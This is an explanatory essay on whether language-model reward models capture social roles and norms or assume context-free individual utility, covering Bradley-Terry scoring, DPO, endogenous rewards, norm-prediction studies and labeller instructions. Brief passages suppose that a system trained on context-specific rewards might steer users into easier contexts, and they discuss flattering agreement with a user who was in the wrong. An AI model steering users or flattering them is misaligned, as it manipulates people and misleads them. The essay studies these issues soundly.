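# Do language-model reward models already encode social context, or do they still assume individual utility?

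## How reward models work and what "context-free individual utility" means

A reward model is a language model retrained to score text. It takes a prompt and a possible reply and returns one number, where a higher number represents a better reply. Companies use these scores to train chatbots in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The scores matter most for questions with no correct answer to check against, such as how frank a reply should be or whose feelings it should spare.

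Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that reward-based training treats people's preferences as unchanging, complete, and independent of both context and other people. "Context-free individual utility" refers to this assumption, which economists would recognise: each outcome has a fixed number that represents one person's satisfaction, whatever the situation, the person's role in it or the alternatives. Reward models may still encode social context, because developers build them from language models trained on a vast amount of writing about how editors, friends and strangers ought to treat each other. But reducing everything to one number, and learning that number from choices between two options, may remove that context.

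Suppose a person types that Sam's draft is weak and asks what to say to Sam, and there are three candidate replies. The blunt one advises telling Sam that the second half does not work and needs rewriting. The hedged one advises saying that this is only one reader's impression, but the second half was hard to follow. The tactful one suggests praising the opening and then asking Sam how the second half is coming along. If the person is Sam's editor, they should probably go with the blunt reply, since softening the verdict would leave Sam with a bad draft and a false idea of it. A friend has reason to be tactful. A stranger on a writing forum, who knows neither Sam nor what Sam was aiming at, does well to hedge. The draft is the same in all three cases, but the person's role differs, and the norm (the shared standard of what is proper for someone in that role) differs with it.

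### From base model to reward model

A pretrained language model, or base model, predicts text by turning the words so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Its output layer then turns that list into a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. To make a reward model, developers replace the output layer with one that has a single output, called the head. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a small linear head multiplies each entry of the hidden state at the end of the reply by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum is the reward, written r(x, y) for a reply y to a prompt x. Everything beneath the head comes from the base model, so whatever the base model learned about editors and friends is available before reward training begins, though the head's weights do not yet reflect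 any of it.

The training data consist of pairwise comparisons, in which a labeller reads a prompt with two replies and picks the better one. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, labellers ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Labellers often also rate how much better the winner is, but Lambert reports that most developers keep only which reply won. Meta used these ratings to train its Llama 2 reward models, then stopped using them for Llama 3 after the gains shrank.

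To get from choices to numbers, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, on which the chance of preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function σ squeezes any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the model so that the choices the labellers actually made come out as probable as possible. For a chosen reply y_c and a rejected reply y_r, that means making the following loss small:

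$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the prompt mentions that the asker is Sam's editor, and a half-trained reward model scores the blunt reply 1.2 and the tactful reply 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a labeller will pick the blunt reply 69% of the time. The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, if the labeller picks the blunt reply, and about 1.17 if the labeller picks the tactful one. The slope of the loss is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so training adjusts the two scores more than twice as strongly after a surprising label as after an expected one.

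If 70 labellers out of 100 prefer the blunt reply to this prompt, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is log(70/30), about 0.85. If 99 prefer it, the best gap is about 4.6. The gap depends on how often one reply wins, so 99 faint preferences can produce the same gap as 99 strong ones. The level of a score also means nothing on its own. Adding 5 to both replies' scores leaves the prediction at 69%, because the formula contains only the difference.

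Gaps between scores also have to add up. If the blunt reply scores 0.5 above the hedged one, and the hedged one scores 0.3 above the tactful one, then the blunt reply must score 0.8 above the tactful one. This lets a model fill in comparisons that no labeller made. It also means that no set of scores can represent circular preferences, such as blunt over hedged, hedged over tactful, and tactful over blunt. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this limit as a reason to replace the single score with a game between competing replies.

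Once the reward model is ready, developers use it to train the policy, the language model that writes the replies. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that accompanies the textbook, gives the usual objective:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's replies. The second is a penalty, scaled by β, for drifting from the model the policy started as. No labeller is present at this stage to correct the reward model's mistakes, so the policy learns them. If the blunt reply scores highest whoever is asking, the policy learns to be blunt with everyone.

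There are several alternatives to scalar scoring. A model judge is a language model that a developer prompts to evaluate replies, often against a written standard, without adding a new output layer. A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a score or verdict. In *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, Wu (2025) attributes the growing popularity of generative reward models to their ability to reason. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Its reward is implicit, meaning that anyone with the policy can compute a score from the policy's probabilities.

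### How utility theory reached reward modelling

The idea of measuring human wants is much older than machine learning. Lambert traces it to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised weighing a good or an evil together with its probability. He then follows it through Jeremy Bentham, who held that everything in life could be weighed, to Frank Ramsey, who first treated the idea quantitatively in 1931.

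RLHF relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. They showed that a person whose preferences obey four axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of some numerical function, called the person's utility. Completeness means that the person can rank any two options, counting ties. Transitivity means that if the person prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Continuity means that for any three options ranked best, middle and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence means that mixing the same third option into two gambles, in the same proportion, doesn't change how the person ranks them.

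The theorem concerns one individual, and the utility in it summarizes that person's preferences and need not measure satisfaction. The theorem does not specify what counts as an outcome. "Sam hears a blunt verdict" could be one outcome, or "Sam hears a blunt verdict from an editor" and "Sam hears a blunt verdict from a friend" could be two, with different utilities. Context is lost only if whoever applies the theorem leaves it out when describing the outcomes.

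Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley-Terry formula in 1952 as a statistical method for ranking items from paired comparisons. Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same model in the 1920s to rank players in tournaments. Each item has a hidden strength, and the stronger item tends to win. Chess ratings use the same mathematics, and they measure playing strength, not anyone's satisfaction. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce connected formulas of this kind to choice among many options. Luce's axiom states that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. The axiom holds if the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to its score, because the odds between two options are then e raised to the difference between their scores. With only two options, this rule is the Bradley-Terry model.

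Researchers joined the two traditions by interpreting the strength as a utility. In the resulting model, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, a "noisily rational" person picks an option c with probability proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where U is utility and β here measures how consistently the person chooses. When β is zero the person chooses at random, and when it is large they almost always choose the option with the highest expected utility. Reinforcement learning needed a reward function to maximise, and a utility inferred from choices seemed to provide one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) finds that most methods assume a human utility function that can serve as the reward, and treat the labeller as a noisy source of information about it.

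It is doubtful that much of utility theory applies to reward models. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert says that essentially none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, are sometimes circular and have many dimensions. That undermines their theorem as a justification for the reward, but a Bradley-Terry model can still predict choices usefully whether or not anyone's preferences satisfy the axioms. The formula came from statistics, and people added the interpretation of its output as a person's utility.

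### Five senses of "context-free"

So whether reward models assume context-free individual utility depends on which part of the package is in dispute. The phrase can mean any of the following:

1. The score ignores the situation.
2. The score ignores whose judgement or norms apply.
3. The score ignores the alternatives on offer.
4. The score puts all values on one scale.
5. The score stands for a person's satisfaction and not for a shared standard.

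These can occur separately. A model judge that compares two replies side by side can take the alternatives into account and still have no information about whose norms apply. A scalar reward model could adjust its scores perfectly for Sam's editor and Sam's friend while putting honesty and kindness on a single scale in both cases.

A reward model can take the situation into account, because the prompt is one of the two inputs to its score, r(x, y). It could in principle rank a blunt reply first when the prompt mentions an editor and last when it mentions a friend. In practice, the score can still fail to reflect the situation, for example when the prompt never mentions the asker's role. If a labeller knew or guessed the role, it affected the label but is not in the text, so the reward model cannot recover this hidden context.

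A reward model can also be context-free even when it takes the situation as input. Suppose that training produces scores of the form a(x) + b(y), where a(x) depends only on the prompt and b(y) only on the reply. Changing the prompt then changes every score, but the gap between two replies to the same prompt is b(y) − b(y′), which doesn't depend on the prompt. The model therefore ranks the three replies about Sam's draft in the same order for the editor, the friend and the stranger. The evidence that a model's preferences depend on context is a preference reversal, in which changing the situation changes which of two replies scores higher. A drop in the blunt reply's score from one prompt to the next isn't evidence by itself, because training fixes only the differences between replies to the same prompt.

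Standard tests of reward models can easily miss such a failure because they mostly count correct choices on a fixed set of examples. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Auditor* that accuracy on fixed samples hides weaknesses that appear only when the input changes. They test for these weaknesses by altering prompts and replies in ten ways, covering noise in what users type and changes in the style of replies, and measuring how far the model's confidence in the right answer falls. Their method looks for models that react to changes that shouldn't matter. Changing Sam's editor to Sam's friend should matter, so a test of social sensitivity has to look for models that fail to react to such changes.

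The objection about whose judgement applies is harder to dismiss on formal grounds, because r(x, y) has no term for the judge. Two labellers can agree that the asker is Sam's friend and still disagree about the reply, if friends speak plainly in one labeller's circle but not in the other's. Under the noisy-labeller reading, their disagreement counts as error around a single true score. Lambert lists whether disagreement is noise or signal among the open questions about preference data, along with who does the labelling and whether paid annotators follow their instructions or their own values. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a textbook by Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo, names differences between people as a key limitation of the standard choice models, and it links DPO trained on pooled comparisons to the Borda count, a voting rule. Developers can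 partly work around the problem by writing the relevant community or standard into the prompt. This makes the standard part of x, but it helps only to the extent that the model responds well to what the prompt contains.

Wu reports that most reward models score each reply independently of the alternatives. The blunt reply about Sam's draft gets the same score whether it is compared with the tactful reply or a savage one, although a human reader might find it harsh next to the first and measured next to the second. It is unclear whether a good evaluator should copy the human, because some of these shifts look like bias, while others reflect norms that depend on what else a person could have said.

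The single scale is the least disputed of the five, at least for scalar reward models. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things that go into the one number. An honest reply and a kind one can receive the same score, but a score cannot represent them as good in ways that do not compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues press this objection but accept that one scale is reasonable in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or doing mathematics homework, where people are content to trade one consideration against another.

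The remaining question is whether r(x, y) measures a person's satisfaction or how well a reply meets a shared standard. The formula fits both, so the answer depends on what the labels record. Labels from users pressing a thumbs-up button plausibly track how pleased those users were. The InstructGPT labellers worked from pages of written guidance on ranking replies by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were, which looks much more like applying a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves describe typical RLHF labels as judgements of how good something is of its kind. If the score does measure satisfaction, it is also unclear whose, since the asker, the labeller and Sam all have some stake in the reply. The two interpretations predict different scores only where pleasing someone conflicts with meeting the standard. For example, an editor who dreads a quarrel with Sam might be happiest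 to hear that the draft can go out as it is, but no publisher would call that good editorial advice.

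## The case that pretraining supplies the social context

The main reason to expect reward models to take social context into account is that they inherit a base model's knowledge of how people treat each other. People write about what editors, friends and strangers do, and what others praise or punish them for doing. A network cannot predict such writing well without modelling those patterns. Preference training is brief next to pretraining and probably leaves most of them in place. If this is right, it hardly matters that people came to interpret the Bradley-Terry formula as a theory of individual utility, because the network that produces r(x, y) already distinguishes an editor's duties from a friend's.

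The argument combines a theory of human norms, experiments on how well language models predict norms, and an analysis of how reward heads learn. No single group of researchers defends all of it, and much of the work is not about reward models.

### Norms as patterns in writing

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), a group based mainly at Google DeepMind, argue in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that people mostly act by completing a pattern, not by working out which option has the highest utility. In their theory, people settle what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. An earlier version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), puts these questions to a language model one after another and includes the first two answers in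 the prompt for the third.

The 2026 paper models a person as a language model with a memory. In its example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. The model retrieves two memories, that Alice is hungry and that Alice likes apples, and predicts what she does next. It probably predicts that she eats the apple, and that prediction becomes her action. If the memory also contains a request from her friend Bob to save the apple for him, the model probably predicts that she eats the banana instead. Alice likes apples in both cases, but that is only one part of the context used to predict her action.

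A utility theorist could get the same result by giving a low utility to eating an apple that a friend has asked for. But the modeller would have to supply that number from outside, whereas Leibo and colleagues want tastes to come from experience and culture. They consider their theory simpler for this reason. That is debatable, because the theory starts with a network that has already absorbed a whole culture, and they accept that it explains less about how culture first arose. They don't deny that incentives affect people, and they treat expected-value reasoning as a procedure that people learn to follow where it is appropriate.

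For reward models, the theory's important claim is that norms depend on role and setting. A judge may do things that a litigant may not, and a loud voice is fine outdoors but rude in a cinema. The theory defines a norm as a pattern of behaviour that a community backs with sanctions, which range from prison to a frown. Novels, advice columns and forum threads contain many examples of such sanctions. If the theory is roughly right about people, learning to continue their writing is close to learning what a person in a given role does next. But the theory assumes a language model with this knowledge and does not establish that real models have it.

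Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, cursing and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. They had ratings from 555 people in the United States, each of whom had judged 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average rating of each scenario.

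The estimates explained 89% of the variance in the averages (R² = 0.89). They were off by 0.68 points on average, and all 555 participants were further from the group's averages than that. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer to the averages than at least 96% of the participants.

The comparison with individuals favors the models because they had to predict the average, while the participants gave their own opinions. A participant who knew the majority view but disagreed with it counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is less a personal preference than an estimate of a shared standard, but they accept that future work should give people the prediction task too. It is also unclear how much of the result is due to pretraining, since all four were chat models that their developers had trained further. And the scenarios vary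 the place much more than the role. They include arguing at a family dinner, for example, but don't distinguish between a parent arguing and a guest arguing, which is the kind of difference that exists between Sam's editor and Sam's friend.

GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 1.27 for mumbling at the movies, which people rated 4.00. The researchers attribute this to the models applying mumbling's generally bad reputation to a setting where it is the considerate way to talk. This resembles a score of the form a(x) + b(y), in which a reply's merit doesn't depend on the prompt. GPT-4.5 also predicted 2.73 for reading in church, which people rated 6.43, probably because they were thinking of hymns and scripture. Different models tended to err in the same direction, so averaging their predictions would not remove the errors.

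### Moral judgements from base models

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested whether they could draw moral judgements out of four open base models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, without any human labels. Using base models gives a cleaner test of pretraining. Their method first labels a few statements true or false at random, then searches for a full set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other.

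They applied this to 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a collection of crowd judgements about everyday conduct. One claim is that it's polite to quit a job with no notice. For all four base models, the labels matched people's judgements at least 81% of the time, so the information was in the network. Direct questions worked much less well, and the smaller of the two Llama models barely beat guessing.

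Results on a second benchmark, ETHICS, varied by type of question. On everyday moral judgements, the method raised the accuracy of the base model Mistral 7B from 67% to 96%. On utilitarian questions, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, accuracy went from 49% to 60%. The utilitarian questions also have a different format, with two statements to compare, which may explain some of the gap. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that base models contain more information about norms than about individual satisfaction.

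Models learn prejudice as well as norms from pretraining. When the researchers asked whether various groups have basic human rights, such as the right to own property, base models gave wrong answers for 12% of the statements and chat models for 10%. The search for coherent labels reduced the error rate to 4%.

Alizadeh and colleagues also trained a reward model without human labels. They used the search to label 4,000 examples, trained a first reward model on those, and used it to label the rest of a set of about 199,000. They then trained a final reward model on the whole set. It judged 71.3% to 75.4% of unseen claims correctly, close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels. This is the most direct evidence that a reward model's norms can come from pretraining, because there was no other source for them. But the test consists of single claims that a crowd has judged, and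 a model could do well on it without adjusting to anyone's role.

### From hidden state to score

For any of this to affect an ordinary reward model, the head has to make use of it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one training comparison changes the score of a reply that the model has never seen. If training adjusts only the head, the change for a new prompt x̄ and reply ȳ is, to a close approximation:

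$$\Delta r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = c\,\big\langle h(\bar{x},\bar{y}),\; h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\big\rangle$$

Here h is the hidden state at the end of a reply, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and summing the results. The factor c is positive, and larger when the current scores disagree with the label. The wording of the replies matters only through their hidden states. If a labeller picks the blunt reply for Sam's editor, the score of a frank reply from a manager to an employee also rises, provided the base model represents the two cases similarly.

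Razin and colleagues note that reward models have performed competitively when only the head was trained and the rest of the network was frozen. All the social knowledge in such a model must predate the preference training. Most developers train the whole network. As evidence that this doesn't change the network much, Alizadeh and colleagues cite research in which post-training mainly altered stylistic words, such as discourse markers. That research was on chat models, so it supports the claim about reward models only indirectly.

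What the reward model inherits from pretraining may matter most during reinforcement learning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that as a policy trains, the text it produces moves further from the examples the reward model learned from. The reward model then has to extrapolate, relying largely on the base model's representation of which situations are alike.

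A critic can accept all this and still object that predicting a norm is different from scoring by it. A base model can continue a bully's or a flatterer's writing as readily as a good editor's. The comparisons have to determine which of these patterns score highly, and they may do it badly.

In a toy example, the hidden state contains just two numbers, one for whether the reply suits the asker's role and one for whether it is blunt. For Sam's editor, the blunt reply is (1, 1) and the tactful reply is (0, 0). A labeller prefers the blunt one, so a head that starts at zero moves in the direction (1, 1) and gives equal weight to suitability and bluntness. For Sam's friend, the blunt reply is (0, 1) and the tactful one is (1, 0). The head scores them equally, even though the base model has represented which one suits a friend. Adding a comparison in which a labeller prefers the tactful reply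 for the friend moves the head by (1, −1) to (2, 0), which gives bluntness no weight.

Pretraining makes a socially sensitive score easy to learn, since one extra comparison was enough here, but it doesn't guarantee one. The comparisons have to include cases in which the blunter response is not the more suitable one. How often real preference data include such cases is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure directly which values and norms finished reward models inherit.

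### Rewards computed from a model's own probabilities

A more radical version of the argument drops the reward head. If a language model has learned norms, perhaps its probabilities can serve as the reward. The two ways to compute this reward behave very differently.

The implicit reward from DPO follows from the usual objective for training a policy. Written out for a single prompt, with π_ref as the reference model from which the policy starts, the objective is:

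$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

To find the best policy, define a new distribution that multiplies each reply's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rewriting the reward in terms of π* turns the objective into β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π*. That divergence is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. Solving its definition for the reward gives:

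$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference, leaving the log-ratio as the implicit reward. A reply that training has made twice as likely scores β log 2, whatever its original probability. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every reply scores zero. The log-ratio therefore measures what the comparisons have changed. The norms that the reference model already followed cancel out, except that they affect how the changes spread to new cases.

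Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, propose a reward that needs only one model and no comparisons. They call it the endogenous reward. A language model's output layer gives every possible next token (a word or word fragment) a raw score, Q(s, a), where s is the text so far and a is the token. They treat this score as the value of adding the token, including everything that may follow. The value of having reached s is then a smoothed maximum over the possible tokens, with α controlling the smoothing:

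$$V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

The reward for the token at step h is its value minus the value of the position it leads to, Q(s_h, a_h) − V(s_{h+1}). A language model converts raw scores into probabilities in such a way that Q(s, a) equals α log π(a | s) + V(s). Substituting this gives:

$$r(s_h,a_h) = \alpha \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h) + V(s_h) - V(s_{h+1})$$

When one adds up the rewards over a whole reply, each V cancels against the next, apart from the first and the last. The value after the final token is zero by convention, so the reward for the reply is:

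$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

V(x) depends only on the prompt, so the rewards for two replies to the same prompt differ only because of their log-probabilities. With α equal to 1, the Bradley-Terry probability that y beats y′ is π(y | x) / (π(y | x) + π(y′ | x)). If the model would write the blunt reply to Sam three times as often as the tactful one, this reward predicts that 75% of labellers will prefer the blunt one.

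The endogenous reward favours what is usual in text, which may not be what is proper. Li and colleagues say that replies that occur often in the training data receive higher rewards. They justify the reward with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from an expert's behaviour, and their proofs assume that the expert acts close to optimally for the true reward. That assumption is fair for a good textbook but poor for a comment thread. If strangers on a writing forum are usually ruder than the forum's members think right, rude replies will receive higher rewards. Li and colleagues also warn that a model could reward itself for socially harmful replies that fit its learned patterns.

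Writing can also misrepresent behaviour. All four models in the study by Strimling and colleagues overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the movies, possibly because books and films show so much of it. Another drawback is that log-probability applies to an exact string of words. The probability of a tactful reply to Sam's draft is split among many possible wordings, so any one of them may score low even if most people would be tactful. Longer replies also tend to score lower, because an extra token can never raise the log-probability.

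Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, raise the same problem for reasoning, where the endogenous reward tracks how likely an argument is rather than whether it is valid. They address this by sampling many solutions, keeping those that pass a check, and rewarding agreement with them. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a reply was tactful enough.

Even so, the endogenous reward did surprisingly well in tests. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that covers chat, maths, code and safety, it picked the better reply 70.2% of the time, against 70.1% for the best of four models trained on preferences. It also responded to context. The researchers gave the model instructions for one of four fields and had it judge pairs of replies from all four. It was right on 76.9% of the academic pairs with instructions for academic work, but on only 30.4% with instructions for entertainment, so its preference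 must have reversed on at least 46% of them. However, the benchmark results come from a chat-tuned version of Qwen2.5, so they can't be attributed to pretraining alone, and a professional field is not quite a social role.

A good reply to the complaint about usual behaviour is that text also records what people approve of. One can show the model a response, ask whether it is appropriate, and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. People usually follow such a question with a judgement, so even a reward for the usual would then track the norm. Li and colleagues show that existing methods of this kind, which ask whether an answer is correct, are special cases of their formula. The question-based method scored lower on RM-Bench, at 64.6%, but that benchmark doesn't test norms, so it cannot show which approach judges tact better.

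### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

The log-ratio also has a weakness. Razin and colleagues trained pairs of reward models from the same language model, with the same comparisons and the same loss, so the models in each pair differed only in how they computed the reward. One used a trained head, and the other, an implicit reward model, used the log-ratio. In a simple experiment, the preferred replies agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both types of model learned this perfectly. When the researchers reworded the replies, the models with a trained head were still right every time, but the implicit reward models were right only about 2% of the time.

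This happens because the implicit reward depends on particular tokens. Raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of alternatives, including paraphrases. If a labeller rewards one tactful reply about Sam's draft, the score of another tactful reply with different wording may fall. A trained head avoids this because it computes the score from the hidden state, which is similar for both replies.

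The gap was smaller when they trained six chat-tuned models on UltraFeedback, a large set of general comparisons:

| Replies in the test | Accuracy with a trained head | Accuracy with implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward models did better on maths and code. None of these tests involved social norms or included the endogenous reward, although it also depends on exact wording. The results are evidence against the idea that a model's probabilities are themselves a good reward. But they arguably support the main argument, because the models with a trained head did better on reworded replies by relying on representations from the underlying language model.

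### Norms that nobody has written down

Text can't supply a norm that exists only in one place. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether language models can learn such norms from other people's reactions. A newcomer controlled by a language model enters a simulated café, shop or post office with a hidden rule, such as using only one of the exits or queueing in a zigzag. Anyone can physically break the rule, but a red X appears on whoever does. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule and must then complete errands without breaking it. The 50 rules are deliberately arbitrary so that familiar customs don't help.

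Claude Opus 5 did best, finishing its errands without a violation in 55.3% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. Human players reached 88%, but this figure is based on the best performance on each rule, so it mainly shows that the tasks are solvable.

The models' beliefs about the rule improved most after they had broken it themselves, less after another agent broke it, and hardly at all when others complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that it had to stay away from members of other groups. It then saw other agents make 173 moves that contradicted this without being penalized, but it gave up the belief only after it was penalized itself. In the theory of appropriateness, sanctions work partly by showing bystanders what is acceptable, and most human players said they had relied at least partly on watching others. Extra training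 helped the models little. A small Qwen model went from 0% to 13.7% at best and still learned almost nothing from the other agents.

Defenders of the pretraining argument can point out that NormGym removes what pretraining provides, and that it tests how agents act, not how reward models score. The jump to 90.7% also suggests that a capable model can apply even a strange rule once someone states it.

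Reward models, too, may be told a norm or have to infer it. Suppose the regulars on Sam's writing forum expect blunt criticism and find hedging irritating. If the prompt says so, a reward model built on a capable base model has what it needs to rank the blunt reply first, even for a stranger. If the prompt contains only an old thread in which regulars mock a hedged comment, the model has to infer the custom from how someone else was punished. It isn't penalized itself while it scores replies, so it has to rely on the kinds of evidence that the agents in NormGym used worst.

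## The case that reward measures fit to a role, not one person's satisfaction

The labels, rather than pretraining, determine which kind of writing scores highly. On one account, labellers judge replies against a standard. Given an instruction such as "choose the more helpful reply", a labeller considers what a helpful assistant would write and picks the reply that comes closer. The score then measures how well a reply fits the assistant's role, whether or not it satisfies anyone in particular.

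Here, the social content enters through the instructions and labels rather than through pretraining. A developer can change it by rewriting the guidance, without changing the base model. But this account depends on the guidance being clear and on labellers following it.

### Goodness of a kind

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accuse reward-based training of assuming context-free preferences, but they also make this argument in its defence. They observe that labellers seldom report what they want for themselves and usually answer a narrower question, such as how well a robot achieves its goal or how well a reply follows the instructions. They call the answer a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement, which concerns how good something is as an example of its kind, rather than how good it is overall or for the user's life as a whole. A labeller who picks the blunt reply for Sam's editor is judging it the better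 piece of assistance, having never met Sam or the editor and gaining nothing from the choice.

They conclude that existing methods already align models with the norms of a role, even though developers describe the methods as alignment with human preferences. If a labeller prefers one reply because it is less harmful, the preference comes from a standard of harmlessness, and the label is evidence of what that standard requires. On this view, the goal of training is not to recover any individual's reward function.

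What a label measures therefore depends on the question asked. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence of what would please them but poor evidence of whether the model ought to generate such stories, because the question left out the copyright holders.

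This argument is about the assistant's role, whereas the running example depends on the role of the person asking. The two are connected, since a good assistant would advise Sam's editor differently from Sam's friend. But "be polite and thorough" is also a standard for assistants, and a reward model that had learned only this standard could rank the replies identically for the editor and the friend. So even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the score doesn't stand for one person's satisfaction.

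Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scalar rewards only in narrow settings, and they expect a reward model trained on one kind of judgement to generalise poorly to other contexts. They base this prediction on what the labels mean and report no experiment testing it. One remedy is to learn a separate reward for each value and adjust the weights to suit the context, perhaps when the user selects a mode. They regard this as several narrow solutions stitched together, and it may give a system an incentive to steer users into easier contexts.

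For a general-purpose assistant, they propose aiming for the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits it is unsure what the person wants and doesn't pretend to know which of two incomparable options is better. It respects the values behind a request and considers other people, such as Sam in the running example.

Several works from 2026 take up all or part of the argument. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, restate it and add that labels record the standard at the time they were collected, while norms keep changing. This is not independent support, because Franklin also co-wrote the paper it restates. *Positive Alignment* (2026) agrees that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences, but it still describes RLHF as treating preferences as the primary source of value, so it accepts the recommendation without the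 claim that current methods already follow it. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tests the idea by holding a named value fixed and checking whether a model acts on it differently in different professional settings.

### What developers ask labellers to do

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the labeller's job. It distinguishes three things a label can be. A label can extend the designers' judgement, with the labeller trying to answer as the designers would have. It can be evidence about something outside the labeller, such as whether a statement is true or whether a community would find it offensive. Or it can carry authority because the labellers represent the public, as a jury does. None of these is a report of how satisfied the asker would be.

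OpenAI's work on InstructGPT fits the description of extension. Its researchers wrote the labeling instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and stated that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When hiring labelers, they also set a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with them. This screening makes sense only if labels can be right or wrong, because a company that wanted to know what people enjoy would have no reason to reject applicants whose tastes differed from its researchers'.

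DeepMind asked labellers whether replies broke particular rules, such as a ban on offering financial advice. Labellers had to mark such advice as a violation even if they would have welcomed it, so their labels could differ from their own preferences. Anthropic gave much less direction. It mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, and it did not select them for agreement with its staff.

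Vague instructions are a problem for the argument. Coyne points out that the InstructGPT criteria do not specify whether labellers should apply company policy, their own view or their community's. The resulting data may mix all three. Coyne suggests this partly explains why labellers often agree so little.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) add in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one labeller may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. The first would favour the blunt reply about Sam's draft, and the second would favour the tactful one. Asking each labeller twice would not reveal the problem, because each applies their own reading consistently.

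They also argue that some labels reflect no settled view, since people tend to answer a question even when they have no opinion. When they removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that labellers probably have stable views where one reply is clearly better. Their evidence is a problem for the idea that reward measures a shared standard, but it is just as much a problem for the idea that it measures individual utility, because a labeller without an opinion has no utility to measure.

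### Flattery as a test

Instructions show what developers wanted, but labellers may not have followed them. Cases where the person asking is in the wrong can help test this. Suppose someone told Sam in front of their whole writing group that Sam's draft had wasted everyone's time, and now wants to hear that honesty required it. Agreement would please the asker, but a good assistant would probably say that the criticism could have waited for a private conversation. Labels should favour that reply over agreement if they track the assistant's role rather than the asker's satisfaction.

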